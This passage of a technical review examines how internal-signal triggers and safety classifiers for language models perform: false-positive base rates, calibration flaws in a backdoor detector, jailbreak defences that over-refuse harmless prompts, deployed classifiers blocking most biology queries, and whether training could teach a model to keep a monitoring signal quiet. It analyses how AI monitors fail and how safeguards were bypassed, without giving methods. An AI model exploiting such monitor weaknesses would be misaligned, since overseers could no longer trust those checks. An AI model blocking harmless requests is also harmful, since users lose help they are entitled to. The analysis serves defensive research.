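Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. A trigger with a 95% detection rate fires on 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If its false positive rate is 13%, the low end of what LCF produced, it also fires on 129,870 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its interventions are on harmful requests.

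In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of triggers that are correct = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

*f* would have to fall to about *πd*, which is about 0.1% here, for half the triggers to be correct. With *f* at 13%, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would only increase the share of correct triggers from 0.73% to 0.76%. Lowering *f* helps much more, as the table shows for a detection rate of 95%.

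| False positive rate | False triggers per million requests | Share of triggers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 129,870 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.5% |

If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the first row would improve only to 6.9%.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common the bad cases are. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can also detect very different shares of the bad cases at low false positive rates. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared supervised probes on nine models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. A probe that combined all the layers had an AUROC only 0.014 higher than the best single-layer probe's, but it detected 7.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts when both had a false positive rate of 3%. The probes' AUROCs fell by about 0.07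 on a harder set that included real users' prompts.

### Triggers that check every token

A trigger that checks every token has many chances to misfire in one answer. If it misfires on a share *q* of tokens, and the misfires are independent, the chance of at least one in an answer of *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a trigger misfires independently on 0.1% of harmless tokens, it has a 63% chance of misfiring at least once in 1,000 tokens. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a misfire rate of only one token in 100,000.

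Real misfires are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If they came in runs of ten, the same 0.1% of tokens would affect only about 10% of answers. The per-token rate alone therefore isn't enough to calculate the per-answer rate, which has to be measured by counting the answers that contain a misfire.

Averaging over several tokens reduces the number of misfires. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes a supervised probe that scores every token. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average at inference, so that a single odd token cannot block a whole answer.

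Suppose positive scores mean harm, and a harmless answer scores −4 on every token except one, which scores +10. The average over 16 tokens is −3.1, so the system does not fire. Averaging also delays detection. If the text turns harmful and every token from then on scores +4, the average does not rise above zero until the ninth harmful token.

LCF avoids the per-token problem by checking only once, before the answer starts. Its false triggers can still accumulate over a conversation. With a false positive rate of 15% and ten independent prompts, the chance of at least one unnecessary abstention is 80%.

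### Why LCF fires more often than intended

LCF sets its threshold so that it should flag 10% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the percentage that it actually flagged.

| Ordinary prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, models with backdoors | 12.5 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Instructions, models without backdoors | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
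| Emails | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Coding questions | 17 | 13 | 14 | 19 |

The rates for emails and coding questions come from the separate calibration described earlier, so even these rates may not hold for an email-reading assistant that uses the general threshold.

Min and colleagues attribute the excess to sampling variance, meaning that 200 prompts are too few to fix the threshold precisely. The expected size of that error is easy to calculate. When 200 prompts determine the top 10%, the true false positive rate typically misses the target by about

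√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Measuring the rate on another 200 prompts adds an error of the same size, which makes about 3 points in all. A single result of 13% or even 15% would therefore be unremarkable.

But sampling error should produce false positive rates on both sides of the 10% target. Of the 56 backdoor tests, 53 had a rate above 10%, one was exactly at 10% and two were below. These tests may not be independent, since one unlucky set of calibration prompts could have raised the rate in many of them. However, the emails and coding questions were calibrated separately on different prompts, and all eight of their rates are also too high. A systematic error is probably making the threshold too low.

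The most likely cause is the weakness in the leave-one-out step mentioned earlier, where the means and standard deviations still include the prompt that LCF is scoring. That prompt pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation, so it looks more ordinary than a new prompt would.

The effect is largest for rare, extreme values. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 199 prompts, and the 200th prompt's value is 3 away from their mean. Measured against the other 199, that prompt is 30 standard deviations out. Including it in the calculation raises the standard deviation to 0.23, which puts the prompt only 12.7 standard deviations out. When the mean and standard deviation are computed from 200 prompts, none of those prompts can be more than about 14 standard deviations from the mean. This limit doesn't apply to new prompts, so they can score much higher than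 equally unusual calibration prompts.

If the numbers follow a bell curve, the effect is only about 1% of a layer's distance, so how many of the excess false positives it explains depends on how often real prompts produce extreme values. One could test this directly by setting the threshold on prompts that were not used to compute the means and standard deviations, and seeing whether the false positive rate falls to 10%.

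Combining layers also seems to contribute to false alarms. In the backdoor tests, the version of LCF that monitors a single layer flagged an average of 10.7% to 13.9% of clean prompts, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 10.7%, compared with 15.6% for the full method.

Even with a corrected threshold, LCF's false-positive rate would be far too high for detecting rare harms. A threshold just above the highest score among 200 calibration prompts would be expected to flag about 0.5% of new harmless prompts. Aiming for 0.1% would take a much larger calibration set, and a higher threshold would miss more attacks.

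### How TERM treats harmless requests on sensitive subjects

Over-refusal benchmarks instead measure the share of harmless requests that don't get a proper answer. *TERM* uses the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and 300 from a similar set called OKTest. These prompts are worded like dangerous requests, for example by asking how to kill a frozen computer program. GPT-4o judged whether each model gave a substantive answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that didn't get one, averaged over the two sets.

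| Model | No defence | With *TERM* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9 | 7.4 |

On its three main models, the first three in the table, the defence made the model refuse fewer harmless requests than before. It was still intervening on harmless prompts in at least one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. A trace of that model's internal states on XSTest prompts showed that the intervention had moved them away from the direction associated with refusal, which is a welcome effect on harmless prompts. An over-refusal rate therefore measures one consequence of false triggers but not how often they occur.

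Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-14B instead refused more harmless requests. Qwen3-14B stopped answering 33 of the 550 harmless requests that it had answered before, and started answering 9 that it had refused. Refusals also rose on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, but only by five and three prompts, which could easily be chance.

In the ablations, removing either the prompt baseline or accumulation caused Llama-3.1-8B to leave about 80% of the harmless requests in these sets unanswered. Both weakened versions still blocked about 94% of attacks, compared with 97% for the full method, so testing only on attacks would have shown a slightly weaker defence and missed the failures on harmless requests.

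The choice of layer matters just as much. The default intervention, at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, left 1.2% of harmless XSTest prompts unanswered. Intervening at the last layer instead blocked 96 to 100% of attacks but also left 96 to 99% of the harmless prompts unanswered. Widening the intervention from the last 8 tokens to the last 128 raised the share of harmless prompts left unanswered from 1.2% to 15.6%.

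The 1.2% may be slightly optimistic. The researchers varied the strength of the intervention, the accumulation, the update rate, the activation threshold and several other settings, and in each test the setting they adopted gave the lowest XSTest rate or tied for it. If they chose the settings after seeing these results, the rate on new prompts would probably be a little higher. Most of the nearby settings for strength and timing gave rates between 2% and 6%, so the defence does not depend on one precise combination.

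*TERM* ranks defences by subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks blocked. On Gemma3-4B, this score rose by 17.5 points, because blocking improved by 20.6 points while over-refusal grew by 3.1. The score gives a percentage point of each equal weight, but a service may receive many more sensitive but harmless requests than attacks. With 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests like those in the benchmarks, the defence would block about 206 more attacks and leave about 307 more harmless requests unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the attacks are.

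### The cost of one false trigger

At a false positive rate of 13%, the million-request service has 137 false triggers for every correct one, so the trigger is worth running only if the benefit of stopping one harmful request outweighs the harm of 137 unnecessary interventions. At a rate of 0.1%, the benefit has to outweigh the harm of about one unnecessary intervention. The acceptable rate therefore depends on what the intervention does to a harmless request.

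A trigger that fires on a harmless input does the least harm when it only adds computation and leaves the answer alone, as when it brings in a second checker that finds nothing wrong. Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion adds computation but can also change the answer. Its fixed firing rate means about 50 interventions in a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens, and rerunning the layers can change the words the model picks.

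When a trigger fires on a harmless input and the system abstains or refuses, the user loses the whole answer. With LCF, the user can at least see that the system abstained, and can rephrase the request or look for help elsewhere. LCF leaves all other answers unchanged.

After steering or damping, the user usually still gets an answer, but it may be worse, and nothing shows that the system intervened. HEST, for example, made 86 correct solutions wrong while correcting 134 others. Steering can also make text less fluent, and a false alarm from a robot's monitor can interrupt a task that was going well.

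*TERM*'s damping also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points (about 36 problems) on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 points (about 50 problems) on Qwen2.5-7B, but barely changed on Gemma-2-9B. No model lost more than 0.7 points on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Damping may affect long calculations more because one disturbed step can make the final answer wrong.

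A defence can make answers worse without raising the over-refusal rate. ROSE, a rival defence to *TERM*, adjusts the word probabilities at every token, like a trigger that always fires. With ROSE, Qwen2.5-7B failed to answer 3.0% of the harmless benchmark requests, compared with 5.0% without any defence. But when a judge compared answers to everyday instructions, the version with ROSE beat the unmodified model only 1% of the time. *TERM*'s answers won 52% of such comparisons, about even.

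CAST, another competing method, steers only when the model's internal state meets a preset condition. Its answers won about half of the comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were general instructions, not attacks, so most of the steering that lowered the Llama result was probably unnecessary.

### False positive rates in deployed classifiers

Safety classifiers that companies run on real traffic show what false-positive rates are achievable and what rates operators will accept. This is a demanding comparison for label-free triggers, because the classifiers described here were trained on labelled examples of the harm they detect.

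Cunningham and colleagues tested their latest system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate is very unlikely to have exceeded 0.05%. LCF's rates on ordinary prompts were 250 to 440 times as high.

The low rate comes partly from using two stages. The probe, which takes almost no compute to run, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe escalated about 110 queries for every one the system would have refused. Nearly all of those escalations were false triggers in a sense, but their only effect was extra computation.

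A label-free trigger might be tolerable as the first stage. At a false positive rate of 13%, it would send the second classifier more than twice as much traffic as the probe did, which would take much more compute but wouldn't harm users. However, the second classifier only checks requests that the first stage flags. On Llama-3-8B, LCF flagged only 27% of plain harmful requests, so the other 73% would get through unchecked.

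Research tests of supervised monitors usually report false positive rates much higher than 0.05%. *GAVEL* (Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3% for Llama Guard 4, a separate moderation model, and 7% for a classifier trained on activations. The average for its own method, which combines several detected features into rules, rounds to zero.

In one evaluation, CAST had an average false positive rate of 60%. In the *TERM* tests, it left only 4 to 18% of harmless requests unanswered. The two evaluations used different prompts, and a request that CAST steered but the model still answered would not count as over-refusal. Even so, the results differ enough that a single false positive rate for a method can mislead unless it is reported with the prompts and counting rule used.

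### Who receives the false triggers

False triggers fall unevenly across users. If a service wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals fall on the 1% of requests that concern biology, then 5% of biology requests are wrongly refused and requests on other topics are unaffected.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an extreme example. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to let fewer harmful requests through. After researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

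The biology safeguards were broader still. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Students, clinicians and people who wanted to understand a symptom or laboratory result lost access to the model's full abilities. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. Researchers working on virology, toxicology or molecular design remained blocked.

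Anthropic defended the false positives by arguing that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Thousands of false triggers could be worth accepting if one correct trigger might prevent a catastrophe. The same argument would not support a 13% false positive rate in a system meant to prevent ordinary factual errors.

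The company also made false triggers less harmful by sending blocked requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a test in which Vals AI gave Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and sent any refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93.2%, but it fell to 55.6% when refusals were counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of the blocked ones correctly.

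The same change in counting lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. A company that looked only at the overall figure would conclude that refusals hardly mattered. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports that fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data switched to the weaker model. This figure is also an average, and it is measured per session rather than per request. If each session contained 20 requests and false triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

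Some harmless requests are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, but catching more harm does not always require a high false positive rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some benign. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences but only 7% of the benign ones. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxin sequences and just one benign sequence, which it said contained invalid codes. A biologist would have had far fewer harmless sequences refused by Opus 4.8 than by Sonnet 5, although Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences.

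False alarms from a label-free trigger like LCF would affect the users whose prompts least resemble the calibration set. If an operator calibrated it on general instructions, it might interrupt programmers or people asking for help with email. The operator could not add an exception for health questions, as they could with a classifier that has written rules, because the trigger has no category for them. The main remedy would be to collect more ordinary examples from the affected users and set the threshold again.

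Users can be charged for false triggers. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier and two others blocked before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose these three categories because they had the lowest false positive rates. Requests blocked before any output in other categories were free.

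## Does a trigger choose better moments than chance or a timer?

An intervention can improve a model's output even if its trigger fires at arbitrary moments. Comparing the whole system with an unmodified model therefore tests the intervention and the trigger together. To test the trigger alone, researchers have to keep the intervention and its frequency fixed and change only when it happens. In the image-caption experiment described earlier, for instance, most of the improvement remained when Alvi and colleagues replaced their entropy-adjusted threshold with a fixed one that fired equally often.

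### Steering at random tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger that carries no information. They used a weighted coin flip at each token to decide whether to add a steering vector to the residual stream. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering every token. Making the text more fearful or sadder required steering more tokens, with a random 70% achieving more than 75% of the full effect.

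Without the coin flip for comparison, someone who tested an entropy trigger on the toxicity task at the same rate and got 95% would probably have credited the entropy signal.

### Six gates with the same budget

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues used the coin flip as a control for five other triggers, which they call gates. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same three goals: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. For each model and goal, every gate used the same steering vector, layer, strength and intervention budget. They tuned each gate on separate prompts to fire at the target rate, and the rates on new prompts stayed within 4 percentage points of the target.

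To build the vector for each goal, they collected 200 texts that showed the behaviour and 200 neutral ones, and ran them through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes an internal state as a combination of a few learned features. They took the ten features that were most elevated in the texts showing the behaviour and combined their directions into one vector. To reduce toxicity, they subtracted the vector instead of adding it.

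| Gate | When it steers a token | Marked text needed for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | When a coin flip, weighted by the budget, comes up heads | No |
| High entropy | When the previous step's next-token entropy is above a threshold | No |
| Rising entropy | When that entropy has risen sharply from the step before | No |
| Reconstruction error | When the autoencoder reproduces the internal state with little error | No |
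| CFP | When the state is poorly aligned with the target behaviour | Yes |
| CLABS | More often when alignment is poor now or has been poor recently | Yes |

Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) measures alignment as the length of the state's component along the steering vector, reversing the sign when the goal is to suppress a behaviour. It steers the token if this number is below a threshold.

CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering) adds a memory. It first converts alignment to standard deviations above or below its usual value, *ŝ*ₜ, and subtracts the result from a target *s*\* to get the shortfall *e*ₜ. It also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls, *ē*ₜ. The probability of steering the token is

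*p*ₜ = *p*₀ + *κ*ₚ *e*ₜ + *κ*ᵢ *ē*ₜ, cut off at 0 and 1

The constant *p*₀ sets the budget. The gains *κ*ₚ (1.0 by default) and *κ*ᵢ (0.2 by default) set how strongly the gate responds to the present and to the recent past. The average covers roughly the last five tokens.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than any other gate in all six combinations of model and goal. At the smallest budgets, they shifted it two to three times as much as the entropy and random gates did. The entropy gates had the smallest effect, so entropy was no better than chance at picking tokens to steer on these tasks. The gates' effects converged at larger budgets, because gates that steer nearly every token steer mostly the same ones.

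A separate test on Gemma compared the parts of CLABS with half the tokens steered. A constant steering probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Responding only to the recent average lowered it by 0.15, responding only to the current token by 0.21, and responding to both by 0.24. Most of the improvement over a constant probability came from responding to the current token's alignment. This is unsurprising because, with the formula's default gains, a lasting shortfall raises the steering probability by 1.2 times its size, and one that reverses at every token still changes it by 1.02 times its size.

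### The effect on fluency

Eshraghi and colleagues tested how steering affects ordinary answers by giving Gemma 200 everyday instructions while steering it away from toxicity. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict and tends to rise when text becomes garbled. They also used two other models as judges to compare each steered answer with the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means that the judge chose the steered answer more often than the unsteered one.

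Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. The table gives the results between these two conditions, with win rates judged by GPT-5 mini.

| Gate | Perplexity, 20% steered | 50% | 80% | Win rate, 20% steered | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 51.0% | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| High entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 | 58.6% | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| Rising entropy | 25.1 | 29.4 | 38.7 | 52.1% | 50.8% | 44.3% |
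| Reconstruction error | 24.3 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 51.2% | 53.4% | 49.0% |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 52.5% | 56.2% | 51.0% |

The choice of tokens mattered a lot here. CFP damaged fluency less when steering 80% of tokens than random steering did at 50%. Steering every token had a win rate of 43.2%. When 80% of tokens were steered, the other judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred the unsteered answers for every method except CFP and CLABS.

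The high-entropy gate has the best win rate in the table, 58.6%, but at small budgets it also changed the target behaviour least. A gate whose edits have little effect will tend to leave answers intact, so a win rate is informative only alongside the size of the behavioural change.

An intervention can do harm even when it is well timed. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear, CFP's win rate fell from 51.6% with 20% of tokens steered to 42.4% with 80%. Sounding frightened usually makes an answer to an everyday question worse, whichever tokens are steered.

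### Why the comparison favours labels

The two winning gates depend on labels, because they measure alignment with a vector built from texts already marked as toxic, fearful or sad. The entropy and reconstruction-error gates use no information about the goal. The experiment therefore shows that a signal built from labels chose better moments than label-free ones. It also suggests that anyone who has already used labels to build a steering vector can use the same vector to decide when to steer, which requires only one dot product per token.

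For fear and sadness, the advantage may be partly circular. The researchers selected the marked texts with an emotion classifier and also scored the results with one, so CFP and CLABS were tracking something very close to the measure of success.

The edits were also not quite the same size for every gate. After steering a token, the system limits the state's component along the vector to between 0 and 40. The steering strength for fear on Gemma was 30. Ignoring a separate rescaling step, a poorly aligned state with a component of 5 would move to 35, while a well-aligned one at 30 would stop at 40, changing only a third as much. A gate that picks poorly aligned tokens can therefore make larger edits with the same budget. How much this helped CFP and CLABS depends on how often the limit took effect. It probably doesn't explain their better fluency, since larger edits usually do more damage.

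The entropy gates were also at a disadvantage because they relied on the previous step's entropy. An entropy gate that reran the uncertain token, as HEST does, might have performed better.

### Where entropy does better than chance

Other experiments show that entropy can carry information about timing. *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) reports one that deliberately disturbed Qwen3-8B as it answered graduate-level science questions, by letting it attend to only part of the earlier text at about 19% of steps. The average output was 12,508 tokens long when the disturbed steps were chosen for high entropy, compared with 10,226 when they were chosen at random. This was a single run, but the difference suggests that high-entropy steps are unusually sensitive, so an edit there could do more good or more harm than one elsewhere.

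In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Given the same preceding text, the two versions' top choice of next token differed at only about 1 to 4% of positions, where the original model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The researchers then generated text with the original model, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the original's entropy was above 1.2. The substitutions applied to at most 8.3% of tokens. This method matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs, came close in another, and substantially improved on the original model's accuracy in the other two.

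Akgül and colleagues also tried a random control, but it inserted random tokens at the positions where the models disagreed, so it tested the choice of token rather than the choice of moment. The missing control would substitute the correct tokens at random positions. Substitution changes nothing where the two models agree, and random positions covering 8% of the text would include only about 8% of the disagreements. The positions chosen using entropy must have included far more than that to recover so much of the gain. However, the correct tokens came from a model trained on problems with known answers, and entropy only determined where to use them.

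For safety, high entropy may even be the wrong condition. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found that entropy averaged 1.30 before points where safety concerns spontaneously appeared in reasoning models' output, compared with 1.47 before other parts of the reasoning. Its method therefore inserts safety reminders when entropy is low. The difference is small, but a designer who assumed that models reconsider when they are uncertain would have set the trigger to fire at high entropy instead.

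The caption experiment gives modest evidence that timing helps. Alvi and colleagues also tried scaling entropy to its range during ordinary writing, so that the signal was no longer at its maximum most of the time. This version intervened on 52% of steps, compared with 58% for the fixed threshold, and 28.5% of its captions mentioned an object that was not there, compared with 30.5%. We would expect better timing to reduce errors with fewer interventions, but the two-point difference in errors was reported without confidence intervals and could be chance.

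### A robot monitor and a plain timer

When failures take time to develop, a timer is a natural control. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a timer with a monitor in simulated tests of *π*₀.₅, a model that operates a robot arm from camera images and written instructions.

The monitor waits until an attempt has run about 20% longer than the time within which three-quarters of successful attempts finished in training. After that, it fires if the arm's motion collapses, according to five constants that the researchers set by hand. In 400 attempts without any intervention, it fired on all 208 failures, but also on 18% of the successes (about 35). Motion can be observed without access to the network, so these figures are not evidence about internal signals, but the experiment's design is relevant here.

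The timer has the same waiting period but doesn't check for motion. A failed attempt normally continues until time runs out, so the timer should also fire during every failed attempt. The motion check can improve on the timer only by not interrupting some slow attempts that would succeed, or by firing at a better moment in a failing attempt.

The simplest intervention was a scripted retreat, in which the arm took 40 steps to return to the position it had held 120 steps earlier, and then the model resumed control. The alternative was a small network trained on successful rescues. The table gives the results for a task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer. Each row covers 972 pairs of attempts. The unmodified model succeeded about half the time.

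| Trigger | Intervention | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Trained network | +13.5 points |
| Monitor | Scripted retreat | +14.9 points |
| Timer | Scripted retreat | +15.3 points |

The monitor had no detectable advantage. When the researchers repeated the comparison, the two scripted versions were equivalent within a preset margin of 5 points. The kind of intervention did matter, because pausing the arm or making it perform a fixed movement changed the success rate by less than 2 points.

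The monitor may have helped slightly elsewhere. With a trained network as the intervention, replacing the monitor with the timer lowered success by 2.2 points on average over three tasks, and by 4.8 points on one of them, placing an object to the left of another. But the main system had a detectable benefit only on the hammer task, so there was little for good timing to improve on the others.

Sheng and colleagues also measured how often failed attempts succeed by chance on a second try. The model's actions are partly random, so an attempt that fails once may succeed the next time from the same starting position. Of the hammer attempts that failed without intervention, 63.5% succeeded with the trained network, but 43.2% succeeded when the researchers ran them again with no intervention.

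### Why removing false alarms did not pay

The researchers then tried to suppress alarms on attempts that would have succeeded anyway. They trained a classifier to recognise these attempts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the hammer task. Using it to withhold the intervention still brought almost no benefit.

The reason is that the two kinds of mistake had different costs. When the network intervened on an attempt that would have failed, it rescued 63.5% of them. When it intervened on one that would have succeeded, it spoiled 29.1%. If a share *s* of the suppressed alarms are false, suppression pays only when

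0.291*s* > 0.635(1 − *s*),

which requires *s* to be above 68.6%. The best classifier reached 63.3%. For every 100 alarms it suppressed, it would have saved about 18 attempts from being spoiled and given up about 23 rescues. Even with the threshold chosen after seeing the results, the success rate rose by at most 0.8 points.

The balance would be different for a trigger meant to detect rare harms. Nearly half of all attempts at the hammer task failed, so a large share of the alarms were correct. If 99% of alarms were false, almost any suppression rule would pass the 68.6% mark, though the mark would be higher if each missed harm were very serious. The classifier also has to work in the setting where it is used, and its AUROC was about 0.5 on tasks it had not been trained on.

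### Fixed schedules for language models

For a language model, the equivalent of a timer is a fixed position in the text. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) had a small model solve problems, with a larger model writing short passages along the way. Entropy at a single token was almost useless for deciding when the small model needed help. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

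A predictor trained on correct and incorrect solutions did much better. It used 85 features, such as how the model's confidence rose and fell over the solution so far, and reached an AUROC of 0.86 on complete solutions. Using it as the trigger solved 91.8% of the problems, compared with 86.5% for the best fixed schedule. But the larger model also wrote more, an average of 141 tokens per problem instead of 104. When Trivedi and colleagues limited the larger model to shorter passages, the trigger solved 87.5% with 98 tokens. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the larger model writing more. Across 21 settings for this model, the trigger beat schedules with similar token use in 16, tied in 3 and lost in 2.

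The trigger has to fire early enough to change the solution, so the predictor must work from only the first part of it. Its AUROC was 0.60 after 16 tokens and 0.82 after 128. On harder competition problems, it was still below 0.6 after 128 tokens. On those problems, the trigger did worse than the best fixed schedule in two of five pairings of a small and a large model, despite using more than four times as many tokens from the large model. A fixed schedule may be the better choice when the predictor becomes accurate too late to change the solution.

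### When an intervention changes its own trigger

Another advantage of random and timed interventions is that they cannot affect their own timing. A trigger based on an internal signal creates a *feedback loop*, because each intervention changes the model's state and therefore the signal that determines whether to intervene again.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports experiments in which moderate steering lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, while too much steering raised it again. An entropy trigger would therefore tend to stop firing under moderate steering, but under excessive steering each intervention could trigger more.

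Eshraghi and colleagues analyse the loop in CLABS with a simple linear model:

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *φ* *ŝ*ₜ + (1 − *φ*)*β*₀ + *g* *m*ₜ + noise

Alignment at the next token, *ŝ*ₜ₊₁, depends on the current alignment and on whether the system steers the current token. The variable *m*ₜ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The persistence *φ* is the share of the current alignment that carries over. The steering gain *g* is how far steering one token moves the next token's alignment, in standard deviations. Without steering, alignment tends towards *β*₀.

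Suppose alignment falls one standard deviation below the level at which it would settle. A share *φ* of that gap carries over to the next token. The gate also responds by raising the steering probability by *κ*ₚ, which moves the average alignment back by *gκ*ₚ. Leaving out the small memory term, each step multiplies the gap by

*a* = *φ* − *gκ*ₚ

The table follows the gap for two illustrative steering gains, with *φ* = 0.8 and the default *κ*ₚ = 1.

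| Tokens after the disturbance | *g* = 0.3, so *a* = 0.5 | *g* = 1.5, so *a* = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.49 |
| 3 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Alignment returns smoothly with the weaker steering, but the stronger steering overshoots, so the gate alternates between steering too much and too little. These swings still die out, but with *g* = 2 the factor would be −1.2 and they would grow. A designer who increased the steering strength in response to a weak effect could cause this without changing the trigger.

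The full analysis includes the memory term. It guarantees that average alignment settles if

0 ≤ *a* < 1 and *gκ*ᵢ < (2 − *β*)(1 + *a*)/*β*,

where *β* is the weight of the newest shortfall in the running average, 0.2 by default. In the stable example, *gκ*ᵢ is 0.06 and its limit is 13.5, so the memory term is nowhere near causing trouble. With the default gains, the condition that matters is that *g* should not exceed *φ*. Anyone applying the guarantee would have to estimate both for their own model.

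Eshraghi and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the linear model. It also requires the steering probability to stay between 0 and 1 without being cut off, which is hard to achieve with the default gains. With *κ*ₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment can move the probability from 0 to 1. If alignment were normally distributed with that standard deviation, at most about 38% of tokens would fall within a band one standard deviation wide. On the rest, CLABS would steer with probability 0 or 1, much as CFP does. The cut-off also prevents the swings from growing forever, but the gate could still alternate between steering and not steering.

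Interventions also affect the budget by changing how often the trigger fires later. Eshraghi and colleagues set their thresholds with steering switched on, because thresholds set on unsteered text would have made CFP and CLABS fire less often than intended. Trivedi and colleagues had the opposite problem: after the larger model's passage, the small model could resume with low confidence and immediately trigger another call. They required at least eight tokens between calls and allowed three calls per problem by default.

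## Does the signal survive further training, and could a model learn to keep it quiet?

Developers often keep training a model after a trigger's threshold has been set. Most of that training is unrelated to the signal and shifts it by accident. Some methods reward the signal directly, because confident answers are more often correct. The most worrying possibility is training that rewards the model for keeping the signal quiet while the bad behaviour continues.

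### Ordinary training can silence a fixed threshold

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by *instruction tuning*, which trains it on examples of good answers, and often by further training on which answers people prefer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how this training changes the "branching factor", the effective number of options for the next token, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy in nats. The training typically divides the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to a fall in entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats. A trigger that fires when entropy exceeds 1 nat could fire constantly there before the training and hardly ever afterwards.

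To see how this affects a fixed threshold, consider the invented model that had to guess the colour of Anna's door. Suppose instruction tuning makes it more decisive.

| Next word after "Anna's front door is" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| green | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| yellow | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| blue | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| **Entropy** | **1.94 bits** | **1.34 bits** |

The threshold is still 1.5 bits, but the system now prints "blue" where it used to abstain, even though the model has no more information about the door than before.

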